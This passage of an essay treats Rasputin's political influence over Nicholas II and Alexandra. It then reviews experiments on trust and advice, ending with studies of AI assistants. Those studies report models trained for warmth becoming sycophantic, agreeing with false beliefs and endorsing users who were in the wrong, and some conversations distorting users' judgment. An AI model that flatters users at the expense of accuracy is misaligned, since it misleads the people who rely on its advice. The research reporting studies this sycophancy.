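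In Smith's view, Rasputin also told Nicholas what he wanted to hear about his right to rule. The two first met only weeks after the revolution of 1905 forced the emperor to concede political reforms and a freer press. Figes, summarising Smith's argument in The New York Review of Books, writes that Rasputin comforted Nicholas when he had doubts and reminded him of his coronation oath to rule as an autocrat. He told Nicholas that he should listen to God and did not need to listen to his ministers or public opinion.

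Nicholas already believed this. In October 1902, three years before he met Rasputin, he wrote to his mother that he must answer to God for his actions and follow his own conscience. He would almost certainly have kept defending autocracy without a starets to encourage him. But Smith told Maclean's that Rasputin came to personify the whole peasantry for the couple, who assumed that if he loved them, all Russians must. Rasputin's praise of autocracy therefore seemed to Nicholas to express the people's opinion, which a minister's praise could not do.

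## How much Rasputin influenced Russian government, 1912–1917

Little of the political advice Rasputin gave before 1915 survives in writing. The evidence improves in September 1915, when Nicholas took personal command of the army and moved to headquarters at Mogilev, about 400 miles from the capital, while Alexandra stayed at Tsarskoe Selo. They wrote to each other in English almost every day, and in her letters she often passed on the wishes of "our Friend", her name for Rasputin and, earlier, for Philippe.

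According to the standard account, Alexandra ran the government while her husband was away, and ministers were appointed or dismissed as Rasputin wished. Figes writes in *The New York Review of Books* that she "took control of the government" with Rasputin's encouragement. Golder (1927) printed many of the letters in *Documents of Russian History 1914-1917* under the heading "Government by the Empress" and thought that Rasputin governed through her.

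Ministers came and went quickly. *The National Monarchy and Its Brokers* (Solovyova, 2005) counts four prime ministers, five interior ministers, four agriculture ministers, and three ministers each for war, foreign affairs and transport between September 1915 and February 1917. Six posts had twenty-two holders in about a year and a half. Nicholas made the appointments himself, but in September 1916 he complained in *Tsar Nicholas to Tsaritsa Alexandra letters* that the changes were too frequent and "make my head go round".

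The turnover doesn't show who caused it, and the letters are only partial evidence. Nicholas and Alexandra did not write when they were together, and Alexandra may sometimes have used Rasputin's name to support her own wishes. But the letters often show what Nicholas thought before the advice reached him. The table applies the influence test to eleven requests that the letters or later writers attribute to Rasputin. Dates follow the Western calendar.

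| When | What Rasputin reportedly wanted | What Nicholas did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1914 | No war | Went to war | Refused |
| June 1915 | No call-up of the "second class" of reservists | Put it off, then called them up by September | Granted, then reversed |
| Summer 1915 | Nicholas to command the army himself | Took command | Explained otherwise: he wanted to lead |
| September 1915 | Alexei Khvostov as interior minister | Appointed him in October | Granted |
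| January 1916 | Boris Stürmer as prime minister | Appointed him about two weeks later | Perhaps explained otherwise |
| June 1916 | No strong advance in the north yet | Had already decided against one | Explained otherwise |
| 1915–16 | Various measures on food supply | Still had no solution in October 1916 | No clear effect |
| September 1916 | Alexander Protopopov as interior minister | Hesitated, then agreed a day later | Granted |
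| October 1916 | An end to General Brusilov's attacks | Ordered a halt, then approved new attacks | Mostly refused |
| November 1916 | Anyone but Alexander Trepov as prime minister | Appointed Trepov | Refused |
| November–December 1916 | Protopopov to stay in office | Kept him | Granted, mainly to Alexandra |

### Khvostov, Stürmer and Protopopov

Khvostov was a right-wing member of the Duma, Russia's elected parliament. Alexandra began recommending him on 11 September 1915, after her close friend Anna Vyrubova had met him. Alexandra told Nicholas that Khvostov was devoted to him and had spoken well of Rasputin. On 30 September she wrote, "Now that Gregory advises Khvostov I feel its right," and saw Khvostov herself. Nicholas replied the next day that he would receive Khvostov as soon as he got home. Nicholas returned on 6 October and appointed him three days later.

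Solovyova follows the historian Sergei Kulikov, who thinks Nicholas had chosen Khvostov by early September as a concession to the Duma, and that Rasputin and Prince Mikhail Andronikov claimed the credit afterwards. Andronikov was certainly capable of this, since he used to give drinks to government couriers, find out whose letters of appointment they were carrying, and hurry to be the first to congratulate the new official. But the early date comes from Andronikov's own later testimony, and it doesn't fit Nicholas's letter of 20 September, which said that the existing interior minister, Prince Shcherbatov, had made a much better impression on him than before.

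Alexandra's later regrets are stronger evidence. In March 1916, when Khvostov had turned against Rasputin, she wrote to Nicholas that she was wretched because "we, through Gregory recommended Khvostov to you". She had no reason to invent this, since Nicholas had made the appointment himself. He had his own reasons to choose Khvostov, whom he had known as a provincial governor, and might have appointed him eventually. But the recommendation very probably got Khvostov the job in autumn 1915.

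Stürmer's case is less clear. Alexandra wrote on 20 January 1916 that she "should still think of Sturmer", and the word "still" suggests that she and Nicholas had already discussed him. Kulikov argues that Nicholas decided alone and that Alexandra and Rasputin found out several days later. She may well have learned of the final decision late, but she had already favoured appointing him. The letter does not show who first suggested Stürmer.

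Protopopov's appointment is the best example of Rasputin getting what he wanted. On 22 September 1916 Nicholas told Alexandra that the proposal had taken him "completely by surprise". He thought Protopopov was probably a good man, but added that Rasputin's opinions of people were "sometimes very strange" and that they must be careful about appointments to high office. The next day he telegraphed, "It shall be done." He did not interview the new minister until 11 October, with a list of Alexandra's questions in front of him.

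Kulikov maintains that Rasputin backed Protopopov only after hearing that Nicholas had chosen him, which is hard to believe given Nicholas's surprise. Protopopov did have respectable supporters, including the president of the Duma, Mikhail Rodzianko, who had recommended him for the trade ministry, and King George V of Britain, who had liked him. Nicholas also hoped for an interior minister who could work with the Duma. These reasons made Protopopov acceptable, but Nicholas had not been considering him for this post until Alexandra and Rasputin pressed for him.

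Protopopov quickly lost the Duma's respect, and in November Nicholas was ready to dismiss him. Alexandra objected that the question was not about "the man Protopopov or x, y, z" but about the monarchy's prestige. She argued that if Nicholas gave way, the Duma would then remove everyone loyal to him. Nicholas kept Protopopov, and wrote on 17 December that his recent days with Alexandra had been "difficult". She clearly changed his mind, but her argument was political, and she could have made it without Rasputin.

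### Advice on the war

Rasputin's most important request, that Russia stay out of the war, failed. In the summer of 1914 he sent Vyrubova a telegram warning that war would be "the end of all things". Her friend Lili Dehn later published the text, so the wording may be unreliable, but Alexandra's letters confirm that he had opposed the war. Nicholas went to war anyway, less than two years after Spala, when Rasputin supposedly became indispensable. Nicholas also disregarded a long memorandum in which Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, explained that Russia was unprepared and that a war with Germany could end in revolution.

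In June 1915 Rasputin objected to calling up the second class, men whom the army had so far left at home. Alexandra reported that he was losing sleep over it. Nicholas decided to call up the recruits of 1917 early instead, and told her that his ministers "gave a sigh of relief". The ministers had their own worries about the second class. In August one of them, Shcherbatov, warned that if the government called these men up without the Duma's approval, it might not get a single one.

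By September the army needed these men, and Rasputin's son was among those called up. Rasputin had begged Alexandra to save him. "Is it possible that I am Abraham?" he telegraphed to Vyrubova, referring to God's command that Abraham sacrifice his son. Nicholas forwarded Alexandra a telegram from Rasputin with the brief remark that the son "is taken, then". He had followed Rasputin's advice not to call these men up while he had other recruits, but stopped when those were no longer enough.

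On 17 June 1916 Alexandra wrote to Nicholas with Rasputin's advice not to advance strongly in the north yet. Nicholas replied that he and his chief of staff, General Mikhail Alexeev, had decided this "a few days ago", and asked her to tell nobody, "not even to our Friend". Without his reply, her letter would make it look as though Rasputin had changed Russian strategy.

During the dispute over Alexei Brusilov's offensive, Rasputin changed his advice about crossing the Carpathian mountains to match the tsar's plan. Brusilov had won a great victory over Austria-Hungary that summer, but by autumn he was losing many men for little gain. In August, Rasputin had hoped the army would not climb the Carpathians, because the losses would be too great. On 4 October, Nicholas wrote that he had ordered a halt. He wanted to attack further south, help Romania and cross the mountains before winter. Rasputin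 said he was very satisfied and that God would bless the crossing.

A day later Nicholas let Brusilov continue after all. Rasputin was "much put out", and Alexandra begged her husband to stop the "useless massacre". Nicholas explained that another general, Vasily Gurko, had gathered enough troops to double the Russian forces at that point. He asked her to keep these details to herself and tell Rasputin only that "Papa has ordered to take sensible measures".

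Rasputin had been urging caution since August and may have made Nicholas readier to halt the offensive. The editor of Nicholas's letters goes further, concluding that Rasputin was largely responsible for ending it. But when Rasputin asked Nicholas to keep to the halt, Nicholas backed his generals. On 10 October Nicholas reported that Brusilov had stopped as instructed, and that he himself had since approved a new joint attack.

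Rasputin's access to military secrets was a more serious problem than his advice. In November 1915 Alexandra promised not to say a word about her husband's secret travel route "except to our Friend", meaning Rasputin. Khvostov later testified that a banker, D. L. Rubinstein, was deciding whether to buy timber in Minsk province and had asked Rasputin to find out whether the army would advance. According to Khvostov, Rasputin came back from the palace and, after some madeira, told his friends that the army would have no guns for two months. Khvostov was a hostile witness, but Alexandra's letters show that Rasputin did hear military secrets, and he was known to talk when he drank.

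### The case that he mattered little

Lieven argues that there is no evidence that Rasputin had a significant political role outside church affairs. In his view, as 1914-1918-online summarises it, gossip and Rasputin's own drunken boasting inflated his reputation. Lieven says ministers turned over because Nicholas needed men who believed in autocracy and could also work with the Duma, and there were very few of them.

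This explanation fits much of the period well. In the summer of 1915, before he left for the front, Nicholas dismissed four ministers to please the Duma. Most members of the Duma then formed an alliance, the Progressive Bloc, and demanded a government that had the public's confidence. Nicholas refused to give up his right to choose ministers but kept looking for people who might satisfy the Duma. He would have gone through ministers quickly even without Rasputin.

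The exception for church affairs is reasonable too, though even there Rasputin was not the only influence. Alexandra wanted Alexander Samarin, the lay official who supervised the Church, removed partly because he was hostile to Rasputin. Nicholas removed him in the autumn of 1915, but the tsar also had his own grievance, since Samarin had signed a protest against Nicholas taking command of the army.

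Solovyova goes further than Lieven. Her City University of New York dissertation compares Rasputin with Nicholas's other unofficial advisers. She finds that Nicholas chose people who agreed with him and ignored them when they didn't. In 1913, for example, the newspaper editor Prince Vladimir Meshcherskii campaigned against the prime minister, Kokovtsov, and Nicholas dismissed Kokovtsov a few months later. Kokovtsov blamed the newspaper, but Nicholas had been siding with Kokovtsov's opponents in the cabinet. Meshcherskii then helped Pyotr Bark become finance minister and soon turned against him as well. Nicholas ignored the attacks, and Bark stayed in office until the revolution.

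Kulikov compared 31 ministerial appointments made between July 1914 and February 1917 with Nicholas and Alexandra's letters. The letters don't mention 15 of the appointments, and Alexandra criticised nine. She and Rasputin strongly supported the other seven, but Kulikov concludes that Nicholas had already chosen these men and was facing objections from one of his ministers. Rasputin secured the appointment of only one of the 78 wartime governors.

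Alexandra's nine defeats make it hard to believe that she ran the government. The rest of the count is less persuasive. It begins more than a year before Nicholas left for the front, and he was sometimes at home, so he and Alexandra may have discussed in person appointments that the letters don't mention. The count also leaves out decisions to keep a minister, such as Protopopov in November 1916. The letters contradict Kulikov's claim that Nicholas had chosen Khvostov and Protopopov before Rasputin supported them.

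Solovyova's general argument is also difficult to disprove, because rejected advice counts as a sign of Nicholas's independence and accepted advice as a sign that he already agreed. The argument needs evidence that he held the opinion before he received the advice. Such evidence exists for the northern front in June 1916, but not for Protopopov.

Figes accepts that Alexandra took control, but thinks the stories about Rasputin had great political effect whether or not they were true. Smith emphasises the stories even more, though he insists that Rasputin discussed matters of state with Nicholas from the start. Figes replies that this interest in the myth is hardly new, citing Joseph Fuhrmann's 2013 biography, which also treats the man and the myth together. None of their arguments requires Rasputin to have controlled general policy. The letters suggest that he had real influence on a few appointments,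 especially at the interior ministry, mainly through Alexandra. He had much less influence on the war, and Nicholas had been defending autocracy long before they met.

Rasputin could also get things done without the tsar. He sold his help with promotions, divorces and appeals for mercy, and sent petitioners to ministers with notes signed "Grigorii". Bark said he almost never heeded the notes. When the agriculture minister, Alexander Naumov, refused one of Rasputin's requests, his staff treated it as an act of heroism, and people telephoned to warn him that a complaint had gone to Tsarskoe Selo. Naumov realised then that Rasputin greatly influenced "the political market". Officials who granted such favours did so because they thought Rasputin could have them dismissed, and that belief gave him some power over them even if Nicholas would never have listened to him.

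### Why the warnings failed

Nicholas often accepted what people told him about Rasputin. "Everything you say may even be true," he answered Stolypin, his prime minister until 1911, and asked him never to raise the subject again. He told Rodzianko that he fully believed him but could not promise to send Rasputin away. Nicholas regarded the matter as his family's private business, so more evidence would have made no difference.

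Alexandra treated opinions of Rasputin as a test of loyalty. In September 1915 she told Nicholas that some people came to her for help while he was away and others avoided her, and "that shows who is devoted to you in the real sense". She counted Khvostov and Andronikov among the devoted. But this test favored ambitious men who were willing to praise Rasputin over his honest critics.

Nicholas also rejected the cabinet's criticism of himself. On 3 September 1915 eight ministers signed a letter begging him not to take command of the army, which they thought would endanger him and the dynasty. He concluded that they were out of touch. He wrote that telegrams of support were arriving from all over Russia, and that Petrograd (the wartime name of St Petersburg) and Moscow were only "two minute points on the map of the fatherland". He eventually replaced most of the eight. Bark, who had signed,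 kept his post even though Alexandra disliked him, so a critic could survive if Nicholas found him useful.

Alexeev kept his post too, though Alexandra tried hard to turn Nicholas against him. In August 1916 she hoped Alexeev would accept an icon from Rasputin in the right spirit. By November she thought a man "so terribly against our Friend" could not do blessed work. When Alexeev fell ill, she decided God had sent the illness to save Nicholas from him.

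Warnings from relatives were no more effective. In November 1916 Grand Duke Nikolai Mikhailovich brought Nicholas two letters that discussed the state of the country and criticised Alexandra. Nicholas sent them on to her without reading them. She was furious, and called the grand duke "the incarnation of evil". In his reply, printed in *The Letters of the Tsar to the Tsaritsa, 1914-1917* (1929), Nicholas apologised for upsetting her. He said the grand duke had never mentioned her when they talked, and that he would have taken her side if the grand duke had done so.

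The police had Rasputin under surveillance for years and collected every newspaper article about him, but did little with the material. When Stolypin asked editors to stop printing such stories, some replied that they would do so once Rasputin disappeared. Khvostov, as interior minister, planned to have Rasputin thrown from a train, then to have him poisoned, and then to have him kidnapped and killed in a car. His subordinates stalled and then told Alexandra about the plotting, and Nicholas dismissed him in March 1916. The scandal must have made it easier for Alexandra to see Rasputin's enemies as scoundrels, since a minister she had thought very loyal had planned to murder him.

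### What people believed

By 1916 many Russians believed that Rasputin and Alexandra were lovers and that they were working for Germany. Figes finds no truth in either story. Alexandra's private letters contain joyful congratulations on Russian victories and prayers for more, which a German agent would be unlikely to write. But she had been born a German princess, Rasputin had opposed the war, and Stürmer had a German name. These facts made the accusation of treason more believable, just as true details had made the forged Jesuit instructions more believable.

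People with access to good information believed it too. A few months before the revolution, Alexeev told a journalist in confidence that Stürmer, the prime minister, was thinking only of an alliance with Germany. He thought Stürmer was deliberately causing hunger riots so that a revolution would give him an excuse to leave the war. Alexeev was running the army and spoke to Nicholas regularly, so if he could believe this, ordinary soldiers had little chance of knowing better.

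Rasputin was not the only source of the fear of treason. In November 1915 Khvostov forwarded a report on the sailors of the Baltic Fleet, who blamed recent defeats on officers of German descent and a "German party at Court". Some expected a revolution that would "wipe out the Romanovs". Golder's extracts from the report do not mention Rasputin.

In a speech to the Duma on 14 November 1916, the liberal leader Pavel Miliukov listed the government's failures and asked whether they came from stupidity or treason. The French ambassador, Paléologue, describes the speech in *An Ambassador's Memoirs* as a "violent indictment" of Stürmer, and he listed Alexandra's "increasing influence" on the government among the main subjects of that autumn. Nicholas replaced Stürmer with Trepov later that month, against the wishes of Alexandra and Rasputin, but this changed few people's minds.

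The sexual rumours did damage in a different way, by making Nicholas look like a cuckold who could not control his own household, let alone a state. One postcard showed Rasputin holding Alexandra's bare breast above the word for autocracy, a pun on the Russian verb "to hold". Figes compares this with the pornography about Marie Antoinette before the French Revolution, which made Louis XVI look equally weak. The palace responded with photographs of Alexandra and her daughters in Red Cross uniform, but prostitutes in the capital had obtained a consignment of nurses' uniforms, so the uniform no longer suggested virtue.

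Nobody can measure how much these rumours contributed to the revolution. Russia had suffered terrible losses, and in October 1916 Nicholas wrote that prices were soaring and people were "beginning to starve". He called food supply "the most damnable problem" he had ever met. Hunger and defeat would have been dangerous for any government. The rumours gave people someone to blame for both, and let officers and conservatives see opposing the tsar as a patriotic duty.

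### The murder

Rasputin survived a first attempt on his life in the summer of 1914, when a follower of a former ally stabbed him. The men who killed him on the night of 29–30 December 1916 were monarchists. Prince Felix Yusupov had married the tsar's niece, Grand Duke Dmitry was the tsar's cousin, and Vladimir Purishkevich was a far-right member of the Duma. They hoped to save the monarchy by removing the man who was disgracing it.

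Some people close to Nicholas and Alexandra thought that Rasputin controlled them by hypnosis. In a letter from late 1916, which Alexander Palace reproduces, a member of the Yusupov family complains that an acquaintance refuses to believe in hypnosis and so "cannot realise how powerful" Rasputin is. If hypnosis had been the source of his power, killing him should have ended his control over the couple.

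The famous version of the murder comes from Yusupov's memoirs. He says that he and his accomplices lured Rasputin to the cellar of Yusupov's palace, gave him poison and shot him in the heart. Rasputin then revived and crawled into the courtyard, by this account, and they shot him again. They threw the body into a frozen river. Smith points out that Yusupov had lost his fortune in the revolution and needed a dramatic book that would sell. He also had to justify a killing, which was easier if the victim seemed almost demonic. Divers did recover the body from under the ice, and for several days women came to the river with bottles and buckets to collect water they believed Rasputin had made holy.

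Alexandra's letter about Rasputin's disappearance left Nicholas "horrified and shaken", and he hurried home. The killers' rank prevented a formal investigation, which encouraged even wilder stories. High society celebrated the murder. Alexandra thought Freemasons were behind it, and according to Figes, the murder made Nicholas more determined to resist reform.

The eleven weeks between Rasputin's murder and the abdication are a rough test of how much he had mattered. Nicholas did not become more flexible, which suggests that Rasputin had not been the main obstacle to compromise. Nicholas kept Protopopov and still refused to let the Duma choose the government. He dismissed Trepov in January, but he had planned to do so before Rasputin died. On 27 December he had written that he would find a substitute for Trepov and "kick him out" once he had done the "dirty work" of closing the Duma.

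The test is imperfect, because Alexandra was still advising Nicholas and grief may have hardened them both. But he behaved much as he had before. On 8 March 1917, the day bread protests began in Petrograd and a week before he abdicated, he wrote to her from headquarters that she was "quite right" to tell him to be firm and act as a master.

The new Provisional Government set up a commission to investigate the fallen regime. One of its investigators, Rudnev, reported that he had seen no incriminating documents about Rasputin's influence in the papers of any senior official. Ministers had every reason to destroy notes from Rasputin, so this does not prove that he never sent any. By then a new wave of pamphlets and pornography was presenting him as the embodiment of the "dark forces" from which the revolution had freed Russia.

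## Experiments on need, trust and advice, from people to AI assistants

Nobody can now test how far Alexandra's fear for her son made her trust Rasputin's opinion of ministers. Psychologists have tested parts of the question on other people, and since 2025 several teams have run large trials with AI assistants. The most useful trials assign people at random to different versions of a system. Without random assignment, the results are hard to interpret because people who rely heavily on an adviser are often already in trouble, which may explain what happens to them next.

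### Human advisers

In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995), the management scholar Daniel McAllister surveyed 194 managers and professionals about their trust in colleagues. He measured emotional trust with questions such as whether a colleague would respond caringly to a personal problem, and competence trust with questions such as whether the colleague took a professional approach to the job. The answers differed enough for him to treat these as separate kinds of trust, though they usually went together. McAllister thought that competence trust tended to come first and that emotional trust grew out of it. A survey cannot prove that order, and Alexandra's trust in Rasputin developed the other way round, since she trusted him with her son's health and only later passed on his advice about ministers.

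Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer studied need more directly in the eight experiments of *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012). They made some people anxious, left others in a neutral mood, and then gave both groups questions to answer with advice available. The anxious people were more likely to seek and rely on advice, apparently because anxiety lowered their confidence in their own judgment. Other unpleasant emotions did not have the same effect. In the later experiments, anxious people also failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or an adviser with a conflict of interest from one without.

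This fits Alexandra's behaviour at Spala rather well, but the anxiety in these experiments was mild and brief, and little depended on the answers. The anxiety paper's findings also need independent confirmation, because Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

### Do people become attached to AI assistants?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before running a trial with them, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of that third, 68% used general assistants such as ChatGPT for this and 5% used companion chatbots.

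OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the first long experiments on the effects of chatbot use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

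People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more appealing company were also more dependent on it, but this is a correlation too.

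Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it could not compare four weeks of chatbot use with four weeks without it. The lack of a difference between conditions therefore does not show that chatbots are harmless.

Kirk and colleagues, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, varied the system's behaviour much more strongly. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each person one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly chose whether people discussed emotional matters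 or British policy.

The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, their users felt about 10 points more connected and understood than users of the colder versions, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They were also more likely to want AI companionship in future. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak.

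These results are questionnaire averages, so the researchers added a small test of behaviour. At the end of the month, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They reported much more sadness at parting than those who did not. But people may have said goodbye out of politeness, and the warmer versions did not produce more goodbyes on average than the colder ones. Among a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high. This suggests that repeated use matters, although the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

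The attachment was not especially satisfying. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week, mostly in the final week, while the feeling of being understood fell by almost as much. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. About 23% of people grew sadder at parting while liking the model less. The researchers calculated that relationship-seeking behaviour added one such person for every 23 exposed to it, an increase of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also emotional, it added one for every 11. They describe this pattern as a signal of dependency, but did not diagnose anyone with an addiction.

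Closeness can also grow with little encouragement. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model used summaries of earlier conversations, another's used answers to a long personal questionnaire, and a third's was given no information about the user. People in all three groups felt slightly closer to the model each day, and personal information made no detectable difference. The comparison between groups is a proper experiment, but the daily rise is weaker evidence because no group went without a model. People who disliked the conversations may also have been among the tenth or so who dropped out.

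By the end, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking human advisers had fallen in two of the groups, but not in the group whose model had the questionnaire answers. The researchers suggest that such a model seemed more obviously like a machine and therefore less like a replacement for a friend, but they did not test this.

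Some people are probably more inclined to form these bonds than others. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 messages from users' chat histories. People who scored higher on attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance from romantic partners, reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 39% of the 168 users found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people.

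The more anxious users also trusted ChatGPT's information more, which is a form of competence trust. They were not significantly more worried about depending on it. Someone who needs reassurance may therefore come to believe a comforting system is also accurate, much as Alexandra did with Rasputin. But this is a survey, and some other difference between users might explain both their anxiety and their trust. It also measured how people attach to partners, not whether they had become attached to ChatGPT. The chat histories were mostly mundane. In a sample of 100 messages from highly anxious users, 59 asked for technical or homework help and 13 were personal, including one that read "Can you please love me?"

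AI companions also have benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long follow-up, people continued to feel less lonely after their conversations. This is good evidence of short-term relief, which matters to someone with nobody else to talk to.

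Longer-lasting benefits are harder to find. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones straight after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over time. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because the emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, while the policy group was better off. The sample was also meant to represent the general population, and very isolated people might benefit more or be harmed more.

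### Does a warmer system give worse advice?

Madame de Maintenon dropped her first director, Gobelin, because he had become too deferential to be useful. AI developers risk a similar problem when they train a model to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth causes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

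In one experiment, researchers took real conversations between people and AI systems and rewrote the systems' replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions that had definite answers. These covered medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average.

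The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In an example with both, a user who felt down about everything said that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected this, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. Such a system would be least reliable for users who are likely to want comfort from it.

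Any extra training might damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often as before. So the main cause was probably something about the warm style rather than a general loss of ability. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also tested models that were only told to be warm. Their accuracy fell too, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

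This is strong evidence that one method of making models warmer also made them less accurate, but it does not show that warmth and accuracy are incompatible. The warm replies used for training contained validating language, and a developer could instead train a model on replies that are kind but correct the user. The tests also used factual questions, whereas people who want comfort usually ask questions that have no established correct answer.

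Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test material came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The forum's users have their own prejudices, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgments.

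The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Some used a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models did, and others used one that did not endorse them. On a seven-point scale, people who used the endorsing model felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

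People also preferred the agreeable model. They rated its answers more highly and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They trusted its integrity and ability more, and some described it as objective or fair, although it was repeating their own view. These results give reason to doubt that users will notice bad advice and go elsewhere. Nicholas likewise kept Rasputin but ended the visits of Professor Wreden, the surgeon who was frank about the tsarevich's leg.

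The experiments compared a model that endorsed people's actions with one that disapproved of them, without a neutral model. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Although the title mentions dependence, the experiments measured trust and willingness to return after a single exposure. Nobody followed the users to see whether they came back or stopped asking friends.

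Cheng and colleagues gave some people warm, human-like answers and others neutral, machine-like ones, and the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is compatible with the work on warmth training, because the experiment controlled whether the answer endorsed the user and changed only its tone. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to change their tone, the content changed too. Together, the results suggest that a friendly tone does little harm to a user's judgment by itself, but that training a model to sound friendly can make it agree too much.

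People trusted answers labelled "AI" less than answers labelled "human", but the flattering answers affected their judgment just as much under either label.

AI advice can still compare well with advice from people. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with a total of 210 participants, in which experts compared AI answers with the most popular advice on Reddit, a large discussion site. The experts ranked the AI answers higher overall, and higher for effectiveness and warmth. An assistant can give better advice than an online crowd on most questions and still fail a user who wants to hear that a quarrel was somebody else's fault. Many of these tests used GPT-4o or other models that developers have since replaced, so the exact error rates may no longer apply.

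### Does attachment give an AI system leverage?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial that recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Some of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of this group later reported following its advice. The figure was about 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Following the advice made people no happier in the long run than having a casual conversation with the model.

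The 75% figure covers only two parts of the influence test, whether the model recommended something and whether the person reported doing it. But an assistant might tell an unhappy employee to talk to the manager when the employee had already been planning to for weeks. To measure influence, researchers would have to ask people before the conversation what they intended to do, and compare them with similar people who got no advice. Self-reports can also overstate how often people follow advice, since people may not want to admit that they ignored advice they had asked for.

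The figure is also not evidence of leverage. These people talked to the model for 20 minutes, which is hardly long enough to become attached to it. They may have followed the advice because it was sensible or easy.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing leverage, because it randomly varied something that made people more attached. Its measure of reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the model between conversations, acting on its advice and using its information. Relationship-seeking behaviour raised this measure by 2.7 points out of 100. The effect is causal but small, and the combined measure does not show how much of the increase came from acting on advice.

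Discussing emotional matters instead of policy had a larger effect, raising reliance by 8.6 points, and the gap widened over the month. People might become more reliant on a system once they confide in it. Another possible explanation is that a conversation about a failing marriage is more likely to produce advice to act on than one about transport policy.

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues also found that people became slightly more receptive to the model's advice with each session. Their closeness to the model rose over the same five days, but the study did not test whether one caused the other. In a task with a bonus supposedly at stake, the model suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People whose model had personal details about them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did.

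In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, by analysing 1.5 million conversations with automated tools that hid the users' identities. They looked for harmful influence, meaning conversations that might distort users' picture of reality, replace their values with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

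Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm, which matches the preference for sycophantic models that Cheng and colleagues found. A rate below one in a thousand can still mean many people when a service has millions of users. But the researchers could usually see only the conversation, not what happened afterwards. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote may have lost control of the decision, or may have decided what to say and wanted help with the wording. The study was also observational, so it cannot show that attachment caused people to give way.

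### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

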